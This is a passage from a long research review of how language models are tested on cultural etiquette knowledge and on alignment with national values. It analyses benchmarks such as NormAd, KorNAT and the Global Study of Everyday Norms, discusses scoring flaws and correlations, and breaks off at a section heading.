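In the results Rao and colleagues first published in 2024, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of the stories correctly when given the rule. Mistral 7B, a small model, got 81.8%, and people got 95.6%. The best models scored between 59% and 63% when given only a country and a value, and between 51% and 56% when given only the country. GPT-4 wrote the stories, which may have given it an advantage. The models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and they did especially badly on stories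 about gifts, because the rules can specify the number, colour and wrapping.

The human score when country and value were given was 91.6%, but it comes from only 36 stories. Three people from each of China, India and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country, and Rao and colleagues counted the majority verdict, which tends to be more accurate than one person's. They did not test people with the country alone, so there is no human score for the level that was most difficult for models.

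The more recent *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* tested 12 models on NormAd stories about three countries, and also found that stating the norm helps, raising accuracy by 17.8 percentage points compared with giving only the country. Changing the language of the prompt altered 9% to 14% of answers, but about as many became right as became wrong.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduces CultureLens, a larger test that is built from the same Cultural Atlas and covers the same number of countries. In each of its 9,261 scenarios, the model chooses between two courses of action, with no neutral option. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present, and the host can open it right away or put it aside. According to the Atlas, Indonesians don't open gifts immediately.

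The table shows how often three models chose the documented behaviour. The row with a value covers only the 3,495 scenarios that have one.

| Information given | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Country | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Country and value | 85.4% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Country and true rule | 93.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Country and false rule | 36.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |

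The models did well even when they weren't told which country the scenario was about. Many rules of etiquette are common to a lot of countries, and sometimes the wrong option is simply the ruder one. Naming the country raised Qwen's score by only 11.4 points, to 87.3%, so most of that score didn't depend on knowing which of the 75 countries was involved. A test of country-specific norms needs to compare scores with and without the country named, because models can answer some questions correctly using general rules of politeness.

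A model's success with a true rule is also weak evidence that it knows the custom. When Arif and colleagues gave the models false rules about different countries, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the models usually chose the action that fitted the rule. They often did this even in scenarios they had answered correctly when given only the country. Following a stated rule is sometimes right, for example if a user says their family opens presents at once. But it is a serious weakness if the rule comes from an unreliable website the model has just searched.

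A correct verdict doesn't prove that the model used the norm in its prompt. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that correctly judged it inappropriate to renegotiate a price after a formal agreement, but reasoned from general business ethics without referring to the norm.

### What "neutral" means in NormAd

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined how the NormAd stories were put together and found that the label "neutral" marks a story that comes with an unrelated rule, not, as readers will probably think, an action that people don't mind either way. They tested seven models on a corrected version of the benchmark, which has 2,615 stories, 797 of them neutral.

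In one neutral story, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The accompanying rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. The story doesn't mention clothes, so "neither" is a sensible answer if the model is given this rule. At the country level, however, the model is given only the story and the word "Peru", and the expected answer is still "neither", although most people would say that Maria behaved well. The word "Peru" doesn't help either, since the story originally came from material about Austria.

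GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, answered "neither" when given the rule, "yes" when given the country and value, and "no" when given only the country. Mistral 7B answered "yes" all three times. The benchmark marks both models' country-only answers wrong, although "yes" is a good answer to the question they were asked.

This happens throughout the benchmark. On average, the seven models labelled 47% of neutral stories correctly when given the rule, 14% when given the country and value, and 5% when given the country alone. Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the total, so a model that never answered "neither" but judged every other story correctly would score 69.5%.

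Singh and colleagues publish each model's accuracy for each label, which makes it possible to calculate a score without the neutral stories:

| Model | All stories, with rule | All stories, country only | Yes and no stories, with rule | Yes and no stories, country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 65.3% | 96.6% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 55.9% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5% | 55.7% | 95.4% | 78.6% |

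Without the rule, Gemini loses only 2.7 points on the yes and no stories, compared with 27.5 by the original score, which makes it look as if it knows little about the countries' etiquette. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss shrinks from 33.6 points to 17.3, which is still substantial. It tends to approve of too much. Given only the country, it accepted 96.5% of acceptable actions but also failed to object to 37.7% of unacceptable ones. In stories about Latin America where someone breaks a rule about gifts, it accepted 19 out of 22 violations, while Gemini accepted one. The two models' original scores at the country level are only 9.4 points apart, which understates how different the models are.

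Singh and colleagues argue that a single answer combines two decisions. One is applicability, whether a rule has any bearing on the action. The other is conformity, whether the action follows the rule. They asked about each separately and scored the answers with Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. For conformity, it is:

J = share of acceptable actions accepted + share of unacceptable actions rejected − 1

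When given only the country and asked to answer "yes" or "no", GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 97.0% of the acceptable actions and rejected 59.8% of the unacceptable ones, so its J was 0.970 + 0.598 − 1 = 0.568. The seven models' average J for conformity fell from 0.876 with the rule to 0.534 with only the country. For applicability, it fell from 0.629 to 0.045, which is almost the same as guessing.

That last figure is due more to a flaw in the question than to the models. In the country-level applicability test, models must judge whether Peru's norms have any bearing on what Maria did. Peruvians surely have norms about greeting a host, yet the correct answer in the key is that they don't apply.

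Explaining the "neither" option doesn't solve this. When Singh and colleagues added a sentence saying that "neither" means the rule doesn't apply, the models got 80% of neutral stories right when given the rule, but only 17% when given the country. The added sentence also made them worse at the yes and no stories. A vague sentence that didn't define "neither" raised accuracy on neutral stories with the rule to 66%, so part of the improvement came from encouraging the models to use the option.

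Asking two questions works better, at least for the strongest models. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna could mostly judge whether a rule applied without being influenced by whether the action was acceptable. The five small models often confused the two. When the prompt included the rule, they were 38 percentage points more likely to say it didn't apply if the character had broken it than if the character had followed it. For Google's small Gemma 4B, writing a short explanation before answering reduced this difference from 56 points to 15.

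The neutral stories are still useful when the model can see the rule. People got 98% of them right in the original study, while the best models of 2024 averaged 42%. Similarly, *Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* reports that adding a rule that didn't apply lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. But a low NormAd score for a country is weak evidence that a model doesn't know that country's norms, unless the researchers report the neutral stories separately.

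Singh and colleagues did not ask people to relabel the stories, so some of the yes and no labels may also be wrong. Like Rao and colleagues, they have no human score for the country level.

### 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies

Even a correct yes/no label doesn't show how acceptable a behaviour is. People in two countries may both tolerate loud laughter on a bus but differ in how appropriate they find it. The Global Study of Everyday Norms measures such differences on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated behaviours in 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating or kissing, with one of 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant.

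In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used this survey to test four models. In their forecasting prompt, they told the model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate the average rating. They asked for each estimate five times and averaged the replies. After a first study with GPT-5, they preregistered two predictions and tested them on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

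They checked separately whether the models got the size of the differences between societies right and whether they got the pattern right, meaning which societies are stricter about a scenario and which are more relaxed. For size, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey's averages. For pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the averages. These fictional ratings of one scenario show why both are necessary:

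| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | | |
| Model X | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model Y | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model X puts the societies in the right order but makes them look too similar. Model Y gives differences of a realistic size to the wrong societies. The real models made both kinds of mistake:

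| Model | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Average error in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The correlations are averages over the 150 scenarios, and 49% to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model, had a correlation below 0.30. Random variation in the survey samples explains little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' estimated differences were still only 0.47 to 0.54 times the size of the measured ones. Correcting the correlations for noise in both the survey and the models' replies raised them only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

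The same models were good at telling which scenarios a given society finds more acceptable. Across the 150 scenarios, their estimates correlated with the society's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. An earlier study found that language models could estimate Americans' everyday norms better than most of its human participants. A model can do well at this without knowing much about any particular society, because people nearly everywhere agree on judgements such as laughing being more appropriate at a party than at a funeral.

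### Kissing, talking and the language of the prompt

The models did much better with some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other three models had nearly the same strengths and weaknesses.

The survey helps to explain this, because participants also said what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would find wrong with it. The more often they chose "vulgar" rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense", the better the models identified which societies disapproved. This was one of the two registered predictions, and it held for all three later models even after Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how much societies differed on each scenario.

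They suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so models have more text to learn from. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public but rarely explain when it is rude to read a newspaper. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation remains a guess.

The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies. This may be partly because these societies' norms are closer to the average of the other societies, which makes them easier to guess. When Eriksson and colleagues accounted for this and for how widely each society's ratings varied between scenarios, most or all of the difference disappeared.

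When the prompt didn't name a society, three models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia. The ratings weren't especially close to Americans' survey answers, so they resemble the models' estimates of American opinion more than actual American opinion.

Most of these prompts were in English, although people had taken the survey in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew. But the larger differences weren't always more accurate. Claude's size ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

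People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so the two countries are a good test of whether the language of a prompt can substitute for knowledge of a particular country. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between them, whether prompted in English or in Arabic. An Arabic prompt may suggest an Arabic-speaking society to a model, but it gives no information about how Algerians differ from Saudis.

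On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28, so the survey may be a poor guide to national norms. But in 54 societies with enough student participants, Eriksson and colleagues found that the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, with a correlation of 0.98. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with students' actual ratings when the prompt told it to predict the ratings of university students, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

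This makes it unlikely that the models failed because they were predicting the wrong age group. The samples may still not represent whole countries, because in most places even the non-students had volunteered for an online survey. The survey's results on belief in God and two other values had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative results, which is encouraging but isn't a direct test of norms about talking or eating.

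People in different countries may also use a rating scale differently. If participants in one country choose the extreme options more readily, the survey will show a larger difference from other countries than really exists. The correction for random variation wouldn't remove this error, because the habit would affect everyone in that country's sample in much the same way.

### Why the estimated differences are too small

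Eriksson and colleagues leave open why the models make societies look so similar. The models may lack information about individual societies, have information that the prompts don't bring out, or be bad at turning what they know into numbers. More than one of these could be true.

Within a society, the models' ratings varied 33% to 58% more between scenarios than people's did, so the models weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. Changing the scale to 0–100, or asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the society, didn't solve the problem. Prompting in local languages improved the results, which suggests that English prompts leave some information unused, but the correlations remained low.

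Giving a model a society's real ratings for a few scenarios and asking it to estimate the rest could separate the explanations. If the model then got the size of the differences right but still confused strict societies with relaxed ones, it would be lacking information, not just handling numbers badly.

### What one correct option leaves out

Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly classified nearly 94% of NormAd's yes and no stories when given only the country, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a correlation of only 0.33 on everyday norms. These are different models, but the results are compatible because the tests require different amounts of detail. Suppose that people in three countries give loud laughter on a bus average ratings of 1.6, 0.9 and 0.2. All three ratings are on the acceptable side of the scale, so a model that estimates 0.9 for every country would answer all three yes/no questions correctly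 but miss the differences between the countries.

The choice of questions probably adds to the contrast. NormAd takes its norms from a published guide, so someone had already considered them worth writing down. CulturalBench also favours clear-cut customs, because it strictly filters questions for agreement among local people. The Global Study of Everyday Norms combines every behaviour with every situation, so it includes many scenarios that no guide would mention. Tests with one correct option may therefore concentrate on the norms that models know best. A high score on them is weak evidence that a model can judge ordinary behaviour such as talking or eating, which people do far more often than exchanging gifts.

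Replacing a yes/no label with an average rating helps, but averages hide disagreement, as they do on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If three of the six dinner guests strongly approved of wine and three strongly disapproved, their average rating would be 0, and the host could think nobody minds.

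## Whether knowledge scores and value scores go together

Norm tests measure knowledge and values at the same time, so they can't show whether a model that does well on one also does well on the other. A person can have either one without the other. For example, an ethnographer who has lived in a Javanese village for ten years might know what guests drink at a wedding, who greets whom first, and what a family owes its neighbours after a funeral. But she might also be an atheist who drinks wine most evenings and thinks adults should marry whomever they like.

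A young man in Rotterdam whose grandparents emigrated from the same village might pray five times a day, think drinking is wrong, and be unwilling to marry without his parents' blessing. But he might never have been to Java, and he would have to ask what to bring to a wedding there.

An ethnographer who has studied a village would easily beat a man who shares the villagers' values but knows less about their customs on a test of those customs. The man's answers to a values survey, however, would be much closer to the villagers' own. If the survey asked how the villagers would answer, the ethnographer would probably do better again.

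Someone who grows up in a Javanese village usually picks up both its customs and its values, so a researcher who tested a mix of villagers and foreigners would find that knowledge scores and value scores rise and fall together. There is less reason to expect this of a language model, which can learn about Javanese weddings from ethnographers and travel writers who don't share the villagers' values. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's knowledge and values separately.

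### Two scores for South Korea

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests knowledge and values for a single country. To write the 4,000 value questions, the researchers took keywords from Korean news and reports on social conflict, had GPT-3.5 draft questions about them, and had people revise the drafts twice. Then 6,174 Koreans answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each question received 219 replies on average, and the researchers weighted the replies to match the population's age, gender, region, income and education.

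The 6,000 knowledge questions come from school textbooks and study guides for a school equivalency exam. They cover Korean, social studies, Korean history, common sense, mathematics, science and English. Most of what Lee and colleagues call common knowledge here isn't everyday cultural knowledge, and some of it, such as algebra, isn't cultural at all.

The two halves of the benchmark have different scoring rules:

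| | Common knowledge | Social values |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | One correct option out of four | The share of Koreans who chose each of five options |
| Points for an answer | 1 if correct, 0 if not | The share who chose the same option |
| Average from random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Best possible average | 1 | 0.450 |

Suppose 10% of Koreans strongly disagree with a statement, 20% disagree, 25% are neutral, 30% agree and 15% strongly agree. A model has to choose one option, so it can score at most 0.30 on this question, by choosing "agree". It could score 1 only if every Korean had given the same answer. Across all 4,000 questions, the most popular option drew 45% of answers on average, so a model that always chose it would score 0.450. On the knowledge questions, which are like a school exam, a model with the same score would have answered more than half of them wrong.

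Lee and colleagues note that a value score above 0.5 would seem to mean agreement with most Koreans, but no model can reach 0.5 under this rule. They therefore add two variants. One merges the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, which raises the best possible score to 0.626. The other treats "neutral" as the only right answer whenever neither side has a majority. In the fictional example, the answer "agree" gets 0.30 under the original rule, 0.45 when the options are merged, and 0 under the neutral rule.

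A fairer comparison of the two halves is how far a model gets from random guessing towards the best possible score:

Rescaled score = (score − guessing score) ÷ (best possible score − guessing score)

The last two columns apply this formula to the results for the seven models:

| Model | Knowledge | Values | Knowledge, rescaled | Values, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.707 | 0.253 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
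| PaLM-2 | 0.664 | 0.331 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.639 | 0.303 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 | 0.386 | 0.260 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Claude 1 | 0.335 | 0.286 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 | 0.322 | 0.252 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.320 | 0.290 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company NAVER trained on a large amount of Korean text, has the best knowledge score but the second-lowest value score. Under the neutral rule, however, it has the highest value score of the seven models (0.414) and is the only one that beats a program that always answers "neutral" (0.388). So its low value score seems to come partly from avoiding controversial topics, and not only from disagreeing with Koreans.

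The value score reflects a difference that Koreans notice. When the options were merged, PaLM-2 had the best score and Llama 2 had the worst. Lee and colleagues showed people the answers and reasons both models gave for 100 value questions. About 107 people judged each pair, and most preferred PaLM-2's answer on 94 of the questions.

A model's value score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with Korea. GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.290 to 0.334 when the researchers asked it how someone from Korea would respond, and to 0.324 when they asked about someone from the United States. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on which country they asked about. The same test would be especially interesting for HyperCLOVA X, but its printed results are almost identical to Gemini Pro's, which suggests a copying mistake.

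*Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark* (Johnson, Reddick and Smith, 2025) proposes CIVIQ, a similar benchmark for the Black community in the United States. It would have the same number of questions and the same two scoring rules as KorNAT, but the pass mark for knowledge would be 0.70 instead of 0.6. Black historians and educators would choose the knowledge topics, such as the Great Migration, because ordinary school materials omit much of this history. That should make the knowledge half more specific to the community than KorNAT's.

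CIVIQ is still a plan, and its two weaknesses are easy to fix at this stage. Johnson and colleagues keep a score of 0.5 as the sign of agreement with a majority, although they know that KorNAT's best possible score was lower. They also intend to use ChatBlackGPT, a model adapted to Black history and culture, to help write the knowledge questions. If they then test it on those questions, it may have an unfair advantage.

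### Correlations across models, countries and items

The most obvious test of whether the two scores go together is to correlate them across many models. Lee and colleagues' results give a linear correlation of 0.34 between knowledge and values, though they don't report it themselves. This figure is very uncertain, because leaving out one model, HyperCLOVA X, raises it to 0.78.

When the school subjects are separated, the value score has a correlation across the seven models of 0.01 with the Korean history questions and 0.74 with the mathematics questions. Solving equations can't teach a model what Koreans think about current affairs. More likely, some models are better at understanding questions in Korean and choosing sensibly among options, which helps with both mathematics and opinions. Any correlation across models has this kind of confounder, since a newer or larger model tends to do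 better on almost every test. A researcher who wants to know whether cultural knowledge matters should at least check that the correlation is stronger for cultural questions than for mathematics.

A correlation across countries would instead show whether a model scores higher on knowledge of the countries whose values its answers match more closely. General ability is less of a problem here because the model stays the same. But having more text about a country could raise both scores, and one country's questions may be easier than another's.

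Some evidence suggests that the two scores rank countries differently. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models are often more accurate on facts about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even when they perform poorly in Chinese or Hindi. GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of the questions correctly for each of the United States, China and India. But when Tao and colleagues placed OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The two studies used different models and questions, so this only suggests that a model can score high on knowledge of a country and low on agreement with its people, or the reverse.

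Arif and colleagues correlated two other abilities across countries. They had models answer their etiquette scenarios in free text. Models were more likely to resist a false rule about a country if they had done well on that country's scenarios without the rule, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.56. However, both scores come from the same scenarios, so both could be higher for countries with easier scenarios.

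A correlation across items, with the model and country held fixed, would show whether a model shares or predicts a country's opinions on the same topics where it knows the customs. Each knowledge question would have to be paired with a value question on the same topic. For example, "What do guests usually drink at a wedding in Indonesia?" could be paired with the survey question about the morality of alcohol. KorNAT can't provide such pairs, because most questions from a history exam have no counterpart among opinions about current news. Even with good pairs, some topics are better documented than others, which could make both questions easier.

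Tests of customs and tests of values should also use the same question format. When told only the country, the models in Arif and colleagues' study chose the documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time in multiple choice, but their free-text answers matched it only 58% to 75% of the time. If a researcher tested customs with multiple choice and values with free text, a gap of this size could appear even if the model were equally good at both.

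Comparing knowledge with agreement requires a value prompt that does not name the country. A persona or forecasting prompt partly tests knowledge, so some correlation is built in. Using the local language instead is a weaker hint and may have little effect. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares models' values on Hofstede's dimensions in English and Chinese and finds no significant difference for most models and dimensions.

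Finally, noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. If reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't noise, the usual correction in psychological testing assumes that:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of knowledge score × reliability of value score)

If knowledge and value alignment had a true correlation of 0.8, but the knowledge test had a reliability of 0.9 and the value test 0.5, a researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.54. Poor reliability is a realistic worry for value tests. Nguyen and Ahmad found that noise for GPT-4o was greater than the differences between models on six of the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A low observed correlation could therefore mean that knowledge and value alignment are unrelated, or that the value test is unreliable.

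### Indian customs and American opinions

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues gave 12 models two tests of values and two of practices. Six of the models were Indian, built for speakers of Hindi and other Indian languages, and six were global, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The value tests were the ten map questions and a set of 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The practice tests were 46 Indian and 20 American questions from CulturalBench, and a set of NormAd stories about the two countries.

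On the opinion questions, they compared each model's answer probabilities with the answers of both populations, using the similarity score based on Jensen–Shannon distance. A model's tilt is the difference between the two similarities:

Tilt = similarity to India − similarity to the United States

Normalised tilt = tilt ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the United States)

The second formula is needed because a model can't lean far towards either country on a question where the two countries' opinions differ only slightly. Its result, the normalised tilt, ranges from −1, the strongest possible lean towards American opinion, to 1, the strongest towards Indian opinion. On the military-rule question, Llama 3.1 8B's similarity was about 0.19 to India and 0.54 to the United States, and the two countries' similarity to each other was 0.48. The tilt is −0.35, and the normalised tilt is −0.35 ÷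 (1 − 0.48), or −0.67.

Sarvam-M, an Indian model, got 79% of the questions about Indian customs right, but its average normalised tilt was 22% towards American opinion. It is the study's clearest example of a model that knows a country's customs fairly well but doesn't answer opinion questions as its people do. The 79% is a share of questions, whereas the 22% is an average lean, so it doesn't mean that 22% of the model's opinions are American. A tilt of zero isn't necessarily good either, since a model that resembled neither population would also get zero.

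Sarvam-M's answers had a similarity of 0.44 to Indian opinion and 0.55 to American opinion. Indian and American opinion had a similarity of 0.48 to each other, so American opinion was slightly closer to Indian opinion than Sarvam-M's answers were. The researchers picked questions on which the two countries differ, which is sensible for measuring which country a model leans towards but makes the countries look further apart than they are on most issues.

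In the published results for the 11 models other than GPT-4o, accuracy on Indian customs has a correlation of −0.73 with the unnormalised tilt. Models with higher accuracy tended to lean further towards American opinion.

The negative correlation does not show that learning about India makes a model more American. Gajendra, an Indian model that answered only 45% of the Indian questions correctly, had no tilt because its similarity to both populations was 0.61. A weak model may spread its probability fairly evenly among the options, so it resembles a divided population and tilts little in either direction. More capable models may put most of their probability on one answer, and that answer is often the more American one. If this is right, general ability produced a negative correlation here, whereas it probably produced a positive one in the Korean results.

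The Indian models that developers made by further training a global model provide a better test, because their starting point is known. Each arrow in the table goes from the original model's score to the Indian version's.

| Original model → Indian version | Indian customs | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
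| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

In three of the four pairs, knowledge of Indian customs fell while similarity to Indian opinion rose, so the two scores can move in opposite directions in the same model. But similarity to American opinion also rose in all four pairs, which again suggests that the Indian versions spread their answers more widely, not that they acquired Indian values. Agarwal and colleagues stress the tilt, a measure on which Sarvam-M is slightly more American than the model it came from. They suspect the training data is the cause, since developers of several Indian models relied on instructions machine-translated from English.

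The fall from 81% to 79% is tiny, equivalent to about one question out of 46. The paper marks it as statistically significant, presumably because the researchers asked each question 120 times, with the options in different orders, and counted every reply. Repeating a question gives a more accurate result for that question, but doesn't show how the model would do on other Indian customs.

Sarvam-M did much worse on etiquette than Mistral, the model it was built from. When told only that a story was set in India, Mistral judged 61% of the stories correctly and Sarvam-M 35%, which is close to random guessing. In one story, Emily passes the salt with her left hand at a friend's house. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable in India, while Sarvam-M judged it acceptable.

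This result is based on only 29 Indian stories. The paper also gives the total as 78 stories in one place and 71 in another, because it counts 49 American stories the first time and 42 the second. Some of the errors may also come from NormAd's misleading "neutral" label.

Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether people would notice these problems when using a model. They gave 115 Indians the same four writing tasks that Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had used, on food, festivals, public figures and a request for leave. Some wrote without help, and others got suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. The average similarity between assisted and unassisted texts, measured with an embedding model, was 0.559 for GPT-4o and 0.575 for Sarvam-M, a small difference.

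For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were non-Indian, such as pizza or Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. After the researchers told Sarvam-M that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian. The model evidently contained knowledge of Indian food and celebrities but didn't use it by default. Its descriptions were still full of clichés such as "spices that tell a story", and the texts were no more similar to unassisted Indian writing than before.

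### Training models on survey answers

Researchers can also change a model's knowledge or values and see whether the other changes too, rather than compare finished models. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures, defined by language and region. For each culture they trained a separate adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's answers but leaves the original model unchanged. They then asked each version whether texts were offensive, using 68,607 texts from 59 datasets.

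The table shows the average F1 score for these judgements and how many answers were unusable, for example because the model ignored the instructions.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 39.2 | 13.2% | 0% |
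| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.1 | 48.5 | 9.4% | 0% |

Only the base version of Llama improved, and Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following. If its score had risen in proportion to the number of usable answers, it would have reached about 25.4, so the increase in usable answers could explain nearly half of the gain. The other three models gave fewer unusable answers but scored slightly lower, so their usable judgements probably got worse. Training a model on how a country's people answer a survey evidently didn't teach it what they find offensive.

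The adapters weren't reliably best at judging the culture they were trained on either. With the instruction-tuned Llama, the adapter trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico did best on the texts for eight of the ten cultures, including the Arabic ones. The adapter trained on answers from Iraq and Jordan did less than half as well on the Arabic texts.

The researchers summarise this with a cultural distinctiveness score. For each culture, they divide its own adapter's F1 score by the best score any adapter got on that culture's texts, then average the ten results. The instruction-tuned Llama got 0.76, which rose to 0.89 when they added NormAd's stories and etiquette descriptions to the training data. Its F1 score for offensiveness also rose, to 40.9, so examples of behaviour helped this model more than survey answers alone. The scores for Gemma and Qwen changed very little.

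Ten identical adapters would get a perfect distinctiveness score of 1, because they would all get the same result on any culture's texts and so tie for best. Qwen's high score of 0.92 could therefore mean either that its adapters were well matched to their cultures or that they hardly differed.

The study also tested factual knowledge with MMLU, a set of questions on subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. After training on survey answers, the average score fell from 35.1 to 33.6 for the base version of Llama and from 45.4 to 42.8 for the instruction-tuned version. The paper's text reports an improvement for the instruction-tuned version, but its table shows a fall. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that learning values can interfere with factual knowledge.

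Some of this interference probably comes from the form of the answers. When the researchers trained the instruction-tuned Llama on NormAd alone, its MMLU score dropped to 19.6, but 72.3% of its answers were unusable. Training on the survey, NormAd and Wikipedia articles about culture together raised the score to 52.6, well above its score before training. Articles about Arab or Bengali culture are unlikely to have taught the model subjects such as chemistry, so this gain probably also came from the form of its answers.

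More importantly, MMLU does not test cultural knowledge, and Adilazuarda and colleagues describe it as having minimal cultural sensitivity. So the falls in MMLU scores don't show that a model taught Korean values forgets Korean customs. A researcher could test this by asking BLEnD's questions before and after training the same adapters. It would be just as useful to train a model only on customs and see whether its default answers to value questions move towards those of the people who practise those customs.

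*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) tests models on cultural and value-alignment benchmarks in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, and compares the models' scores with linguistic properties of their training data. The property most strongly linked to performance differed between languages, models and types of benchmark.

### Equal ratings for different reasons

Researchers can ask people what is wrong with a model's answers instead of testing knowledge and values separately. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 Arabic prompts on sensitive topics such as religion, gender and family. Most came from conversations in which users of an Arabic chatbot had flagged an answer as culturally inappropriate. Three native speakers then rated six models' answers from 1 to 5 and explained each rating in writing.

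Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84, and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, averaged 3.83. The table shows how often people gave certain reasons when they rated an answer 1 or 2:

| Reason for a low rating | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 | Fanar 2.0 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular or Western framing | 28% | 33% | 6% | 19% |
| Excessive neutrality | 18% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| Scriptural or factual error | 6% | 6% | 29% | 26% |

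Gemini usually got its facts right but treated questions as open to debate when the raters considered them settled. Fanar took the positions the raters expected but supported them with misquoted verses and invented sayings of the Prophet. Gemini was therefore stronger on knowledge, and Fanar on agreement with the raters' values. A single average rating hides this difference, so a developer who saw only the averages wouldn't know whether to fix a model's facts or its positions.

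The position a model takes also seems much easier to change than its knowledge. When Altinisik and colleagues added one sentence telling Gemini to answer from Arabic cultural norms, its rating rose to 4.57, higher than any Arabic model's. This rating came from a program trained on the human ratings, whose predictions correlated at 0.74 with people's ratings of models it hadn't seen. An instruction like this can't supply facts the model lacks, so Gemini must already have known enough to argue from those norms.

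Altinisik and colleagues describe position and accuracy as largely independent, but their table isn't enough to prove this. The percentages are shares of each model's low ratings, so more complaints about framing leave a smaller share for factual errors. This could explain part of the contrast between Gemini and Fanar. Qwen had substantial shares of both complaints, which shows that a model can fail in both ways. To measure how independent the two are, raters would have to score every answer, including the ones they liked, separately for facts and position.

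## Why knowing a custom does not ensure acting on it

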